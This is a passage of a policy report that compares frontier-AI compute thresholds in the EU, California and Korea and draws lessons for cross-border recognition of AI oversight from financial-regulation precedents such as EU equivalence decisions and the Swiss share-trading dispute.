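| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The forecast counts only new training runs, so several products built on one run count once. It also leaves out models that companies never announce. It misses many more models far below the frontier, because small models are less likely to be notable, and the true number there could be four times higher. The forecast also doesn't account for developers changing their plans because of regulation.

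In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) expect between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Sexton cites projections for 2030 of 357 models above 10^25 and 239 above 10^26, which leaves 118 between the two thresholds. That would be about a third of the EU's total, compared with nearly all the models that had a compute figure in mid-2025. The mismatch would therefore shrink as a share of covered models but grow several times over in number.

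These forecasts also cast doubt on a common criticism of Korea's law. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that a threshold ten times higher than Europe's ensures that "very few models will ever meet the criteria". That may have been fair when the decree came out, but Epoch expects the average notable model to reach Korea's threshold of 10^26 FLOP by 2030. If the law still covers few models then, it will be because of its other two conditions.

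### Why compute tracks capability less well

Compute is a reasonable guide to capability among models of the same generation, and Epoch's benchmark method works only because the two are correlated. Compute is much less reliable for comparing models from different years, because training becomes 1.8 to 5.3 times more efficient each year, according to estimates Epoch cites.

Suppose training a model to a certain level of ability took 10^26 FLOP in early 2025. Two years later, at the slower rate, it would take about 3 × 10^25, which is inside the EU's top tier but below California's threshold. At the faster rate it would take under 4 × 10^24, which is below the compute thresholds for the EU's top tier, the US states and Korea. A tenfold fall in the compute required, equal to the gap between the American and European thresholds, would take between about 17 months and almost four years.

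Efficient training also makes compute estimates less reliable. Inflection reported that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute used for GPT-4, which comes to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch's estimate of GPT-4. Epoch raised this to 10^25 because the model outperformed its predecessor, which had used that much. But a better model may not need as much compute if it is trained more efficiently. Using Inflection's 40% figure, the model would fall below the EU threshold.

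Distillation weakens the link further, as Model C showed. Maldonado describes other ways to derive a cheap model from an expensive one, including pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little, and quantization, which stores parameters less precisely.

Reasoning models raise a different problem. They write out intermediate steps before answering, and often do better when they write more of them. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP for a 1,000-token answer, and about 100 times more if it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning. The extra computation can make the model considerably more capable but doesn't change its training total, so a developer can allow longer reasoning after release without approaching any threshold.

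Both the EU and California count the compute used in reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, but not the compute the model uses to answer. The Commission's draft guidelines excluded methods that improve a model only while it is in use, and the final version counts compute used to improve the model before deployment. For a similar reason, Epoch avoids estimating the training compute of reasoning models from benchmark scores. Epoch considers it an open question how the compute used for answers will affect the size of future training runs.

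### When only the host state regulates the model

The EU, as host state, has no Californian oversight of Model A to rely on, however highly it rates California's law. Federal testing would not help either, since the companies that CSIS lists as having signed testing agreements are far larger. The start-up has to deal directly with the Commission, which has to examine the model without help from a home regulator.

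The mismatch matters much less when the EU is the home state and California is the host. The French company Mistral trained Mistral Large 2 with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, by Epoch's estimate, so the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk. California has no frontier duties for a model of that size, so it has nothing to waive. Recognition is unavailable only when the host covers the model and the home state does not, and in practice that host is usually the EU.

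Mutual recognition would be easier between California and Korea. Their thresholds are the same size, so when Korean law covers a Californian model, California law usually will too.

The EU could close most of the gap by raising its threshold to 10^26, which would also leave the Commission with fewer models to supervise. By Epoch's 2025 estimates, however, the presumption would not have applied to 23 models, most of which would have had no equivalent oversight in the US. The Commission could designate some of them individually, but it would have to justify each designation.

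### The largest developers and the next tier

One reply is that the most dangerous models come from a few very large companies, and every regime covers those. The Commission describes systemic-risk models as the work of "a handful of companies". Epoch's list mostly supports this. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI account for about 70% of the models on it, and their strongest new models are likely to exceed 10^26 FLOP. For these models, it is more useful to ask whether the home state's duties match the host's.

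Even a large company can have models on both sides of a legal threshold. Epoch speculatively estimates that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below California's threshold, and the larger Claude Opus 4 with enough to exceed it. This is a fairly minor problem for recognition, because the home regulator already knows the company, which probably uses similar safety procedures for both models. A host could reasonably give that some weight.

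The reply fails for the next tier. The other ten models on Epoch's list came from seven companies: Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection, Mistral, NVIDIA and Zhipu. Epoch estimates that each used between 1.0 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. They therefore exceed the EU threshold, except possibly the two Inflection models on the boundary, but not the Californian or Korean thresholds.

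Whether the mismatch lasts depends on how these developers catch up. If their training compute grew as fast as that of the largest runs, a company at 3 × 10^25 FLOP would pass the American threshold of 10^26 in less than ten months, and the mismatch would disappear for its new models. If they catch up through efficiency instead, their models could become very capable while staying below that threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, had no model among Epoch's 33, yet Sexton counted DeepSeek V4 as one of seven frontier models in May 2026.

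Chinese open-weight models are the hardest case for recognition. China's rules focus on services offered to the public in China, so a European regulator can learn little from a chatbot's registration there about what someone abroad could do with the downloaded weights. If the model is also below 10^25 FLOP and has a genuinely open licence, EU law requires its developer to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, but not to provide technical documentation or appoint a representative in Europe. The Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities were alarming. It would then have to evaluate the model with its own staff and enforce the duties against a company that may have no office in the EU.

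## How do financial regulators decide that foreign rules are equivalent?

Banks, brokers and exchanges have long been subject to regulation in more than one state, so financial regulators have had decades to work out when a host state can rely on a home state's regulation. They use several forms of recognition, which differ mainly in how much the host state has to trust the home state.

### Forms of recognition

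| Form | Whose rules the firm follows | What the host must trust |
|---|---|---|
| National treatment | The host's | Nothing abroad |
| Exemption | The home state's, if it has any | Nothing abroad, but the host limits the activity |
| Conformity assessment | The host's | Foreign testing bodies |
| Substituted compliance | The home state's for some duties, the host's for the rest | Foreign rules and supervision, duty by duty |
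| Equivalence decision | The home state's, within one area of regulation | Foreign rules and supervision across that area |
| Mutual recognition agreement | The home state's, within the areas agreed | The same, plus the partner's promises |

National treatment is the usual approach in the United States, according to the European Commission's *EU equivalence decisions in financial services policy* (2017). A foreign firm meets the same requirements as a domestic one, so the host country's regulator never has to study the foreign country's regulatory system. Frontier AI laws mostly treat foreign developers this way today.

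An exemption frees the foreign firm from the host's rules. Foster (2024) points out in *The Magnificent Seven*, a survey of these techniques, that unconditional access is the only kind of relief that does not depend on trusting the home state. The host can protect itself by limiting the activities or customers an exemption covers. The UK's Overseas Persons Exemption covers only certain activities, and one Australian exemption covered only firms that dealt with wholesale clients.

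In conformity assessment, approved bodies in the home state check a product against the host's rules. The UK and the US have such an agreement for certain goods. Although it is called a "mutual recognition agreement", each country accepts the other's testing but keeps its own rules. Foster doubts that this method could work in finance, because home regulators would have to learn and enforce the host's long and complicated rulebook. It may suit AI better, since a host could write a short test protocol and let a foreign laboratory run it.

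Substituted compliance also requires trust in the foreign rules. A foreign clearing house can register with the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most derivatives, and then meet a US requirement by following a comparable rule in its home country. In 2007 Tafara and Peterson, two officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock and bond markets, proposed a broader version. Foreign exchanges and brokers would have applied individually for an exemption from SEC registration, and the SEC could still have pursued fraud.

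An equivalence decision covers a country's whole regime for some activity, so any firm under that regime can benefit. The host country has to trust the foreign supervisors to keep enforcing their rules after the decision, but it can limit how much it relies on them. For example, a clearing house from a country that the UK Treasury has found equivalent normally stays under its home supervisor. If the clearing house is systemically important to the UK, the Bank of England supervises it too, unless the Bank chooses to rely on the home authority.

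A mutual recognition agreement binds both sides to recognize each other's rules, so each state gives up some freedom to change its mind. Foster found few such treaties in finance and wonders whether governments prefer unilateral arrangements because they can end these on their own.

### The EU's procedure

A country usually starts by asking the European Commission for an assessment. The Commission considers the request but need not act on it, and even a country that meets every criterion has no right to a positive decision. The Commission also weighs wider policy, such as sanctions and tax cooperation, which leaves room for political judgement.

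The Commission then looks at the risks that the country's firms could bring into EU markets. According to its *Equivalence in the area of financial services* (2019), it expects stronger assurances from "high-impact" countries, whose firms EU customers would use heavily. Close neighbours therefore face a harder test than distant ones. Pennesi's *The EU equivalence regime in financial services* (2020) describes how, after Brexit, the EU came to regard the UK as a "super-systemic jurisdiction" and wanted UK rules to stay close to its own.

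The assessment itself has three tests:

- The foreign requirements must be legally binding.
- The foreign authorities must supervise firms effectively and enforce the rules.
- The foreign regime must achieve the same results as the EU's.

The results test assesses outcomes, so the foreign law can use different wording and methods. The supervision test guards against countries that copy the EU's rules but do not enforce them. Some EU laws add criteria, such as protection for confidential information or comparable access for EU firms to the foreign market.

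To assess a country's rules, the European Commission sends questionnaires to that country's authorities and discusses with them how the rules work in practice. The EU's supervisory agencies for banking, insurance and securities often provide technical advice. Since about 2019 the Commission has generally published its draft decisions for 30 days of public comment.

A committee of member state representatives then votes on the draft, and the Commission normally needs its approval. The European Parliament can send observers to the committee but has no vote. The decision may cover all or part of a foreign regime, run for a limited time, or depend on conditions. In some areas, including clearing, an EU agency must also approve each foreign firm before the firm can benefit from the decision.

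After the decision, the EU's agencies monitor the country and report confidentially to the EU institutions every year. For example, the European Banking Authority (EBA) must track changes in regulation, supervision and enforcement in countries that benefit from decisions under EU bank capital law. The EU's insurance agency visited Bermuda to check how its authorities were applying their rules. If a country falls short, the Commission can review and withdraw its decision.

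By February 2017 the European Commission had adopted 212 equivalence decisions covering 32 jurisdictions, including 17 for Japan and 16 each for the US and Canada. By July 2019 the total had passed 280, for more than 30 countries. Foster puts the number of countries at 39. The Commission's web page *What the EU is doing and why*, last updated in December 2025, lists decisions under each law but gives no newer total. That month the Commission also published renewals for the insurance rules of Brazil, Japan and Mexico.

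These totals make recognition look broader than it is, because each decision covers a narrow area. In 2017, for instance, South Korea had a positive decision on its clearing houses, but that decision did not cover Korean investment firms.

### How the EU assessed American clearing houses

A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller of a derivative and guarantees the trade to both. If one of its members defaults, the clearing house must close out that member's positions, and prices may move against it in the meantime. It therefore collects a deposit, called initial margin, to cover the losses it might suffer over a set number of days.

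The EU's securities agency, ESMA, advised the Commission on the American rules in September 2013. The Commission took another two and a half years to adopt its decision. The text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/377* (2016), compares the two sets of rules:

| Rule | US (CFTC) | EU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin on members' own exchange-traded positions | At least 1 day of losses, net | At least 2 days, typically net | US clearing houses must use 2 days |
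| Margin on clients' exchange-traded positions | At least 1 day, gross | At least 2 days, with no gross requirement | Accepted |
| Keeping margin stable as markets swing | No specific rule | One of three methods | US clearing houses must use an equivalent method |
| Money set aside to survive defaults | Enough for the two largest members, but only at some clearing houses | Enough for the two largest members at every clearing house | US clearing houses must have enough for two |
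| Cash available at short notice | Enough for the largest member, plus a plan for any shortfall | Enough for the two largest members | Accepted |

A clearing house that collects margin on a net basis lets opposite positions cancel out, while one that collects on a gross basis charges for each client's position separately. Suppose one contract needs $1,000 of margin to cover one day of losses. Under a common simplification, losses grow with the square root of time, so covering two days takes about $1,414. A member holding 100 contracts of its own would deposit $100,000 under the American one-day minimum and about $141,400 under the European two-day minimum. The Commission closed this gap by requiring margin that covers two days.

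Now suppose the member has two clients, one betting on a price rise with 60 contracts and the other on a fall with 40. The net position is 20 contracts, so the margin under the European method is $28,280. Under the American method, margin is due on all 100 contracts and comes to $100,000, despite the shorter period. The Commission concluded that collecting margin on gross positions made up for the shorter period, and attached no condition to client margin.

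That conclusion depends on the clients' positions partly offsetting each other. If both clients bet on a rise, the net position is also 100 contracts, and the American method again collects $41,400 less. On these assumptions, it collects less whenever the net position exceeds about 71% of the gross position. An outcomes-based assessment can therefore be right for typical market conditions but wrong when most customers take the same side.

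A clearing house can stabilise margin by any of three methods: adding a buffer of at least 25% that it can run down when margin rises, giving periods of market stress at least 25% of the weight in the calculation, or setting a floor using ten years of price data. The Commission exempted certain agricultural contracts from the margin conditions because their users were mostly American non-financial businesses and the risk to EU firms was negligible.

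The CFTC did not have to rewrite its regulations to meet these conditions. American clearing houses write their own internal rules, which become legally binding once the CFTC approves them. The European Commission required those rules to include the additional standards, and ESMA had to verify this before recognising a clearing house. California's frontier AI law is roughly similar, since large developers must comply with the safety frameworks they write. A host jurisdiction could ask a developer to add commitments to its framework, although no Californian agency approves the framework in advance.

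EU clearing law also requires the foreign country to have its own system for recognising foreign clearing houses, and the Commission accepted the CFTC's substituted compliance as meeting this requirement. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts equivalence decision for CCPs in USA* describes EU equivalence and CFTC substituted compliance as the two key parts of a deal announced in February 2016. The deal benefited clearing houses on both sides. Giancarlo (2016), in *Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo on European Union Determination*, welcomed the end of a "regulatory stalemate" and said the deal avoided unacceptable changes to four decades of US margin policy.

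### When regulators define the same thing differently

The CFTC oversees only some of the contracts that EU law treats as derivatives. The SEC oversees others, such as those on a single company's shares. The European Commission limited its 2016 equivalence decision to the CFTC's part, so if a clearing house is registered with both agencies, the decision covers only its CFTC business. An EU decision recognising California's AI oversight would likewise leave out models below the state's compute threshold.

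The CFTC and SEC also disagreed about who counted as a "US person", a status that helps determine whether American rules on swaps, a type of derivative, apply to a trade abroad. Guidance that the CFTC issued in 2013 generally treated an offshore fund as a US person if Americans owned most of it. Under the SEC's 2014 rule, a fund was a US person if it was organised in the United States or had its main place of business there, regardless of who owned it. A fund's main place of business was usually the office where its manager directed the investments.

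Under those texts, a Cayman Islands fund with 60% American ownership and a manager in London would normally have counted as a US person for an interest-rate swap but not for a swap on one company's shares. In 2020 the CFTC adopted a definition that largely matched the SEC's. The two agencies took six years to align their definitions, even though they belonged to the same government and regulated many of the same dealers.

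### What trade law requires

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), a World Trade Organization treaty, generally requires each member to treat suppliers from all other members equally well. Recognition favours some countries over others, but Article VII allows it subject to conditions. An annex also allows recognition of other countries' prudential measures, which protect customers and the stability of the financial system.

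A state that signs a recognition agreement must give other interested members an adequate opportunity to join it or negotiate a comparable one. If it grants recognition unilaterally, it must let other members show that their regimes deserve recognition too. Article VII also forbids using recognition to discriminate between countries or disguise a trade restriction. A recognition agreement can cover finance alone, whereas a free trade agreement under Article V must cover a substantial range of service sectors.

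These duties are in tension with the EU's position that no country has a right to an assessment. Foster leaves open whether Article VII applies to unilateral equivalence decisions, because the treaty's preamble protects each member's right to regulate. Even if it does, a country that challenged a refusal would find it hard to win, because the host could argue that it had rational grounds, which might include doubts about whether the two governments could still cooperate in good faith.

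Article VII therefore gives an excluded country a stronger claim to a fair hearing than to a favourable result. If the EU recognised American oversight of AI services but refused even to consider South Korea's, Korea could argue that it had been denied a fair hearing.

### Which states can recognise each other?

Verdier (2011) argues in *Mutual Recognition in International Finance* that mutual recognition between two states is likely to work only if they have similarly developed markets, similar regulatory aims and similar capacity to enforce their rules. Existing financial links and similar legal systems also help, because regulators need to know each other's firms and markets.

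The argument is that once a state's firms have access to a foreign market, the state has an incentive to cheat. It can attract business by supervising its firms lightly, while foreign customers bear part of the risk. The partner country may not notice in time. Verdier cites the SEC's failure to uncover Bernard Madoff's fraud and the weakness of Iceland's financial supervisor before its banks collapsed in 2008. Outsiders could not easily see either problem before the losses came.

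A partner can usually respond only afterwards, by ending the arrangement. The threat of ending it deters a state that values long-term access to the other market, but not so much one that wants quick gains. A state with a large financial sector also has more reason to supervise it well. The EU's internal market avoids much of this problem because common institutions write rules and enforce them against member states, but Verdier found no other region with comparably powerful institutions.

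In August 2008 the SEC and Australian authorities signed an arrangement that fits this account. They compared their systems at a fairly general level, then agreed to share detailed supervisory information, tell each other about major rule changes and review the comparison at least every five years. Either side could leave on 60 days' notice. Each country kept its own definition of the investors whom foreign brokers could serve. In the US, an individual generally needed at least $25 million in investments, while an ordinary Australian investor could qualify with A$2.5 million in assets or A$250,000 in annual income.

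When Verdier wrote, the SEC had not granted any exemptions under the arrangement. The financial crisis had turned attention to stricter regulation, and several of the programme's supporters had left the SEC. Large American brokers also had little reason to lobby for it, because they already had access to many foreign markets. Similar rules are not enough for mutual recognition unless firms in both countries want the market access it offers.

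Verdier also doubts that recognition can make a weakly regulated country improve its rules. There are examples on both sides. Canada kept its securities rules close to the American ones partly to protect an older arrangement that let its companies use Canadian documents in the US. But when the EU required foreign financial conglomerates to have equivalent supervision at home, the SEC created a programme to supervise the large investment banks. This gave the EU a supervisor to rely on, but Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers both collapsed while they were in the programme.

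A state can recognise a fairly unfamiliar regime if it gives up little by doing so. The EU has made equivalence decisions for countries as different as Canada, Mauritius and Thailand. It recognised Mauritius and Thailand for their oversight of auditors, which is a narrow area, and it can withdraw its decisions whenever it chooses. These decisions don't contradict Verdier, whose conditions matter more when two states open large markets to each other.

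### The UK–Swiss agreement

The UK and Switzerland signed the Berne Financial Services Agreement in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 January 2026 (Skandamis, *The Berne Financial Services Agreement between Switzerland and the United Kingdom*). A Swiss government summary, *Agreement between the Swiss Confederation and the United Kingdom on mutual recognition*, describes it as the first binding treaty in which two international financial centres recognise each other's legal and supervisory frameworks as equivalent. Earlier treaties, such as one between the UK and the US on insurance, covered less.

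CMS's *UK Implementation of the Berne Financial Services Agreement* explains that the agreement lets eligible Swiss investment firms deal with professional and high-net-worth clients in the UK without British authorisation. Firms must be authorised at home and listed on a register before they can use it, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Berne Financial Services Agreement for UK and Swiss firms*. They can serve only wholesale and sophisticated clients.

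The agreement also covers some clearing and margin rules. British and Swiss firms that trade derivatives directly with each other can use either country's margin rules, according to The Global City's *UK Switzerland BFSA Report*. Swiss clearing houses still need recognition from the Bank of England. Clearing houses that are important to the other country's financial system may face extra requirements, so the host country keeps some control.

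The agreement largely supports Verdier. Both countries are rich, have large financial sectors and already had a treaty on insurance. But Switzerland has a civil-law system and England a common-law one, which suggests that similar markets and capable regulators matter more than similar legal systems.

The agreement also goes further than the SEC's arrangement with Australia, because it is a binding treaty that limits how either side can withdraw recognition. The UK government's *The Berne Financial Services Agreement* describes a managed process for withdrawing recognition and later restoring it. The regulators have also signed a separate memorandum on cooperation. But the agreement is less than a year old, and it will be easier to judge after a firm that uses it has failed.

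### The American test for foreign stablecoins

A stablecoin is a digital token that an issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The GENIUS Act, which became law in 2025, generally bars foreign issuers from the US market unless the Treasury finds their home country's regulatory regime comparable to the American one. The test is in the U.S. Code's *Exception for foreign payment stablecoin issuers*.

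The Treasury can make such a finding only if every other member of a committee of senior financial officials recommends it. The home country must not be under comprehensive US sanctions or on the Treasury's list of primary money-laundering concerns. The issuer must also register with the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, and hold enough reserves in the US to meet its American customers' redemption demands. Those customers would still have some protection if the foreign supervisor failed.

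The finding is unilateral, and the other country need not admit American issuers in return. An earlier draft of the law relied on reciprocal agreements negotiated by the Federal Reserve, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation, and the final law still allows such agreements as a separate route. Dropping the reciprocity requirement made it easier to recognise a country whose own market matters little to American firms, but it also removed one of the main reasons a foreign government might want to protect the arrangement.

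The test has barely begun to operate, and the Treasury does not appear to have found any country comparable yet. In August 2026 the Treasury proposed rules on who may issue stablecoins in the US. The ban on unlicensed issuers should take effect on 18 January 2027, and wider limits on trading platforms should follow on 18 July 2028, according to Unchained's *Treasury Proposes GENIUS Act Rule Governing Offshore Stablecoins and U.S. Exchanges*.

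The proposal also had to define who is in the US, much as the CFTC and SEC had done for swaps. According to AIMA's *Treasury Seeks Public Comment on GENIUS Act Proposed Rulemaking*, the Treasury would look at where individuals are physically present, with an exception for temporary visitors, and at where companies are incorporated or have their main place of business.

The UK may well be the first country to benefit. In July 2026 the American and British treasuries published a joint blueprint for closer cooperation on stablecoins, according to PYMNTS's *US and UK Open Door to Cross-Border Stablecoins* (2026). Verdier's argument predicts a finding for the UK, so a better test would be an application from a country with many stablecoin issuers and little experience of supervising them.

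## When has politics decided equivalence?

Swiss stock exchanges are the clearest example. In December 2017 the European Commission found that Switzerland's rules met every legal condition for equivalence. Eighteen months later it let the decision lapse because the Swiss government had not endorsed a treaty on other subjects. The UK left the EU with almost the same financial rules as the remaining members but has received only two equivalence decisions, both temporary. Political and technical reasons are harder to separate in its case.

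### Why Swiss exchanges needed EU recognition

In January 2018 the EU began to restrict where its investment firms could trade shares. If a share trades regularly in the EU, a firm must normally trade it there or on a foreign exchange that the Commission has found equivalent. This rule, the share trading obligation, covered large Swiss companies such as Nestlé and Novartis because their shares traded on EU platforms as well as in Zurich. Without an equivalence decision, EU firms would have had to stop trading these shares on the Swiss exchanges, their main market.

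Foreign firms do the great majority of share trading on SIX Swiss Exchange, Switzerland's largest exchange, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Finanzmarktinfrastrukturgesetzes* (2022), a government dispatch to parliament. Firms from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) made up almost 60% of the exchange's foreign members. The US and Hong Kong had no comparable rule, so Switzerland needed recognition only because the EU had chosen to adopt one.

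Under that rule, the Commission checks four conditions. The foreign state must authorise and supervise its exchanges, and the exchanges must have clear rules for admitting securities. Companies that issue securities must inform investors regularly, and the law must prevent insider dealing and market manipulation.

On 13 December 2017 the Commission recognised exchanges in the US, Hong Kong and Australia, with no time limit. Eight days later, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2441* (2017) assessed Switzerland against each of the four conditions and concluded that it met them all, but set an expiry date of 31 December 2018. When considering an extension, the Commission was to look in particular at progress towards a treaty on a "common institutional framework" between Switzerland and the EU.

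### The link to the treaty

Switzerland is not an EU member and deals with the EU through about 120 separate agreements. The two sides had been negotiating since 2014 over a single framework for interpreting and updating them. Bruegel's *The consequences of Switzerland's lost equivalence status* (2019) identifies the main disagreements as state subsidies, wage protection and the free movement of EU citizens, none of which affects how a stock exchange operates.

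*Last-Minute Christmas Gift With a Catch*, by the Swiss think tank foraus, recounts that a draft decision leaked in November 2017 had no time limit and did not mention the treaty. It describes the final version as the first EU equivalence decision to refer explicitly to political matters. But some people in Switzerland had already proposed linking equivalence for the exchanges to the money Switzerland pays towards EU enlargement. Until then, Swiss negotiators had insisted on purely technical criteria. The think tank considered the Swiss proposal a mistake because it invited the Commission to respond in kind.

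The European Commission's *MiFID II* (2017) press release gave two reasons for treating Switzerland differently from the United States, Hong Kong and Australia. First, every share in the Swiss top 20 index traded in the EU, so Swiss trading affected EU markets more than trading in the other three did. Second, EU governments had decided not to give Switzerland further market access until the treaty was in place. All but one of the 28 member states backed the decision.

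The first reason is a reasonable argument for watching Swiss exchanges closely, and the Commission did plan regular reviews and an exchange of information with FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator. Only the second reason, which is unrelated to the quality of Swiss supervision, explains why an extension should depend on a treaty about wages and subsidies.

In December 2018 the European Commission renewed the decision for six months, after Germany's financial regulator asked for a renewal in July. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/2047* (2018) repeated the earlier findings almost word for word and set an expiry date of 30 June 2019 in light of progress on the treaty. Negotiators had agreed on a full draft, and the Swiss government was consulting on it at home. Any further extension would require the Swiss government's "full, final and clear endorsement" of the draft, according to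 the press release reproduced in Mondo Visione's *European Commission Proposes To Extend Equivalence For Swiss Share Trading Venues* (2018).

In June 2019 the Swiss government asked for clarifications on the three disputed subjects instead of endorsing the draft. Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president, offered clarifications but ruled out renegotiation, and the Swiss parliament then told the government to seek more talks or find other ways to improve the draft. The equivalence decision expired on 30 June, although the Commission had not found any fault with the exchanges.

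### The Swiss ban

Switzerland had prepared for the loss of EU equivalence. Since January 2019 a Swiss ordinance had required foreign trading venues to obtain FINMA's recognition before they could trade Swiss shares. FINMA could not recognise a venue whose home jurisdiction restricted trading on Swiss exchanges. The government designed the rule to have no practical effect while EU equivalence lasted. On 1 July 2019 the finance department added the EU to its list of restrictive jurisdictions, and trading in Swiss shares on EU platforms stopped.

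The ban worked because the EU's share trading obligation applied only to shares that traded regularly in the EU. Once EU platforms could no longer trade Swiss shares, the obligation stopped covering those shares, and EU firms could trade them in Zurich. Companies already listed in both places kept both listings.

Before the ban, platforms based in the EU had handled about 30% of trading in Swiss shares. McDowell, a journalist at The TRADE, published figures from SIX in *The only game in town* that show where this trading went:

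| Share of average daily turnover in Swiss shares, 2019 | June | July | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIX Swiss Exchange | 37% | 50.9% | 52.7% |
| Banks and brokers filling clients' orders from their own holdings | 22% | 25.6% | 23.9% |
| Private deals outside any venue | 20.8% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| Rival platforms (the remainder) | About 20% | Almost none | Almost none |

The rivals' 20% was about a third of all trading on exchanges and platforms, and most of it moved to SIX. The platforms were largely in London, according to BloombergQuint's *Why Swiss Spat With EU Is Spilling Into Stock Markets*. The UK, which was about to leave the EU, therefore lost much of the business, and the other 27 member states lost less from the dispute.

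SIX (2020) reported that its share of trading in leading Swiss companies rose from an average of 70.8% in 2018 to 85.6% in 2019. That is roughly the average of six months at the old level and six months at nearly 100%. Its total turnover grew by 8.5%, which it attributed partly to the ban.

Reports of the first month can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Watson (2019), in *Brexit*, reported that SIX's volume rose by about 20% between June and July, in what a spokesman called the strongest July since 2008. McDowell reported that overall trading in Swiss shares fell in July. SIX's share of the market grew by more than a third, so if its volume rose by only a fifth, the whole market must have shrunk by about 13%. Trading is usually slower in summer.

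The evidence on costs is mixed. Virtu Financial, a trading firm, found that shares in small and medium-sized Swiss companies had become about 20% more expensive for large investors to trade. SIX's data showed that spreads, the gaps between buying and selling prices, widened slightly in August but were narrower in September than in June. For large companies, they fell from 0.040% of the price to 0.036%. SIX gained from the ban, so it had a reason to present it favourably. Spreads also don't capture the full cost of a large order, which can push the price against the buyer even when the quoted spread is narrow. Some fund managers preferred having all the trading in one place, and the Swiss firm Unigestion reported lower costs.

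The ban was harder on Swiss companies that wanted to raise their profile in the EU. They could no longer add a listing on an EU exchange, and buying an EU company with their own shares became more difficult, as Mondaq's *Switzerland again allows dual listings in the EU* explains.

### How the ban ended

The UK left the EU on 31 January 2020, and Switzerland then applied the ban to the UK separately. Britain had copied the share trading obligation into its own law, so British firms would also need an equivalence decision to trade in Zurich. The UK recognised Swiss exchanges from 3 February 2021, and Switzerland lifted the ban on British platforms the same day. The platforms relisted more than 200 Swiss securities, according to The TRADE's *SIX aims to keep more than 70% of Swiss share trading*. By mid-2022 their market share was roughly back to its earlier level.

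The EU and the UK applied the same obligation to Swiss exchanges, but the EU refused to renew recognition while the UK granted it. The UK had its own motive, since London's platforms wanted the business back. Even so, its approval makes it very unlikely that a weakness in Swiss regulation explains the EU's refusal.

Switzerland broke off the treaty negotiations with the EU in May 2021, and in 2023 its parliament approved moving the ban from a temporary ordinance into ordinary law. The dispute over share trading ended only when the EU amended its share trading obligation in 2024 to cover only shares with identification numbers from the European Economic Area. This excluded Swiss shares, so EU firms could trade them in Zurich without an equivalence decision.

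Switzerland lifted the ban for the EU on 1 May 2025 because the EU had changed its law. The Swiss government was still seeking recognition, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council to remove EU from stock exchange protection list* (2025). Share trading on the Swiss exchange grew by 10.5% that year, to 874.8 billion francs (SIX, 2026). This suggests renewed competition did not hurt the exchange badly, but Swiss share prices also rose strongly, which increases turnover in francs.

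### The UK after Brexit

In 2020 the Commission sent the UK questionnaires covering 28 areas in which it could assess British rules. Those rules were nearly identical to the EU's because the UK had applied EU law for decades and helped write much of it. By June 2022 the UK had received two equivalence decisions, both time-limited, and only one was still in force, according to a parliamentary release published by Wired-Gov. The EU bought 37% of Britain's financial services exports in 2019.

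Both decisions protected EU users of British infrastructure. The one still in force covers clearing houses, on which many EU banks depended. The other covered the British system that settled trades in Irish shares, and it gave Ireland six months to move settlement elsewhere. In most other areas, British firms wanted access to EU customers, and the EU could manage without those firms.

Similarly, in share trading, the UK never received an equivalence decision like the one Switzerland lost, but ESMA narrowed its reading of the trading obligation as it applied to Britain, which spared EU firms some disruption. The UK also had less need for equivalence because British firms do most of the trading on British venues.

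The UK was more generous towards the EU. In late 2020 a House of Lords committee noticed that several British regulations had recognised EU rules, apparently indefinitely, and asked the Treasury whether this was part of a deal, according to Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services Bill Debate* (2021). The UK had good reasons to recognise EU rules, since British investors and companies benefit from EU services, but it could no longer offer that recognition in exchange for something.

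Switzerland had made a similar choice with investment funds, bringing its rules close to the EU's and recognising EU funds without asking for anything in return. In 2016 ESMA recommended that the EU let Swiss fund managers market their funds across the bloc, but the EU did not activate the scheme that would have allowed this. Other non-EU countries did not get this access either, so the case is better evidence that goodwill is a weak strategy than that the EU was hostile to Switzerland.

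The House of Lords European Affairs Committee concluded in 2022 that the UK should not base its financial services strategy on equivalence. The committee felt that the EU was holding Britain to a higher standard than other countries, and several witnesses described the process as more political than technical, according to Orrick's *The European Affairs Committee Reports on the UK-EU Relationship in Financial Services* (2022). The government replied that the lack of equivalence decisions was not a problem, Financial Institutions News reported.

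Relations have improved since then, but mainly through regular discussion. In June 2023 the two sides signed a memorandum on regulatory cooperation originally planned for early 2021. Their 2025 summit did not cover financial services. That November the Lords committee asked the government whether it was content with the existing framework, according to MLex's *UK government asked to assess framework for EU-UK financial services cooperation* (2025).

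### Bargaining tool or proper caution?

The European Commission openly considers more than technical criteria when it decides on equivalence. In a policy paper published four weeks after the Swiss decision lapsed, it called equivalence a "unilateral and discretionary act" and described the process as "primarily a risk management exercise". It wrote that decisions must be compatible with sanctions and tax policy, the fight against money laundering, and "other relevant external policy priorities".

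Scholars disagree about which description fits better. *The importance of being equivalent*, by the political scientists James and Quaglia, finds support for both in the history of the rules. While the UK was an EU member, it pressed for equivalence provisions that would keep the EU open to foreign firms, many of which operated from London. France, Germany and other continental countries wanted the provisions mainly to stop financial instability from entering the EU from abroad, but also as leverage in negotiations with other countries, especially the United States.

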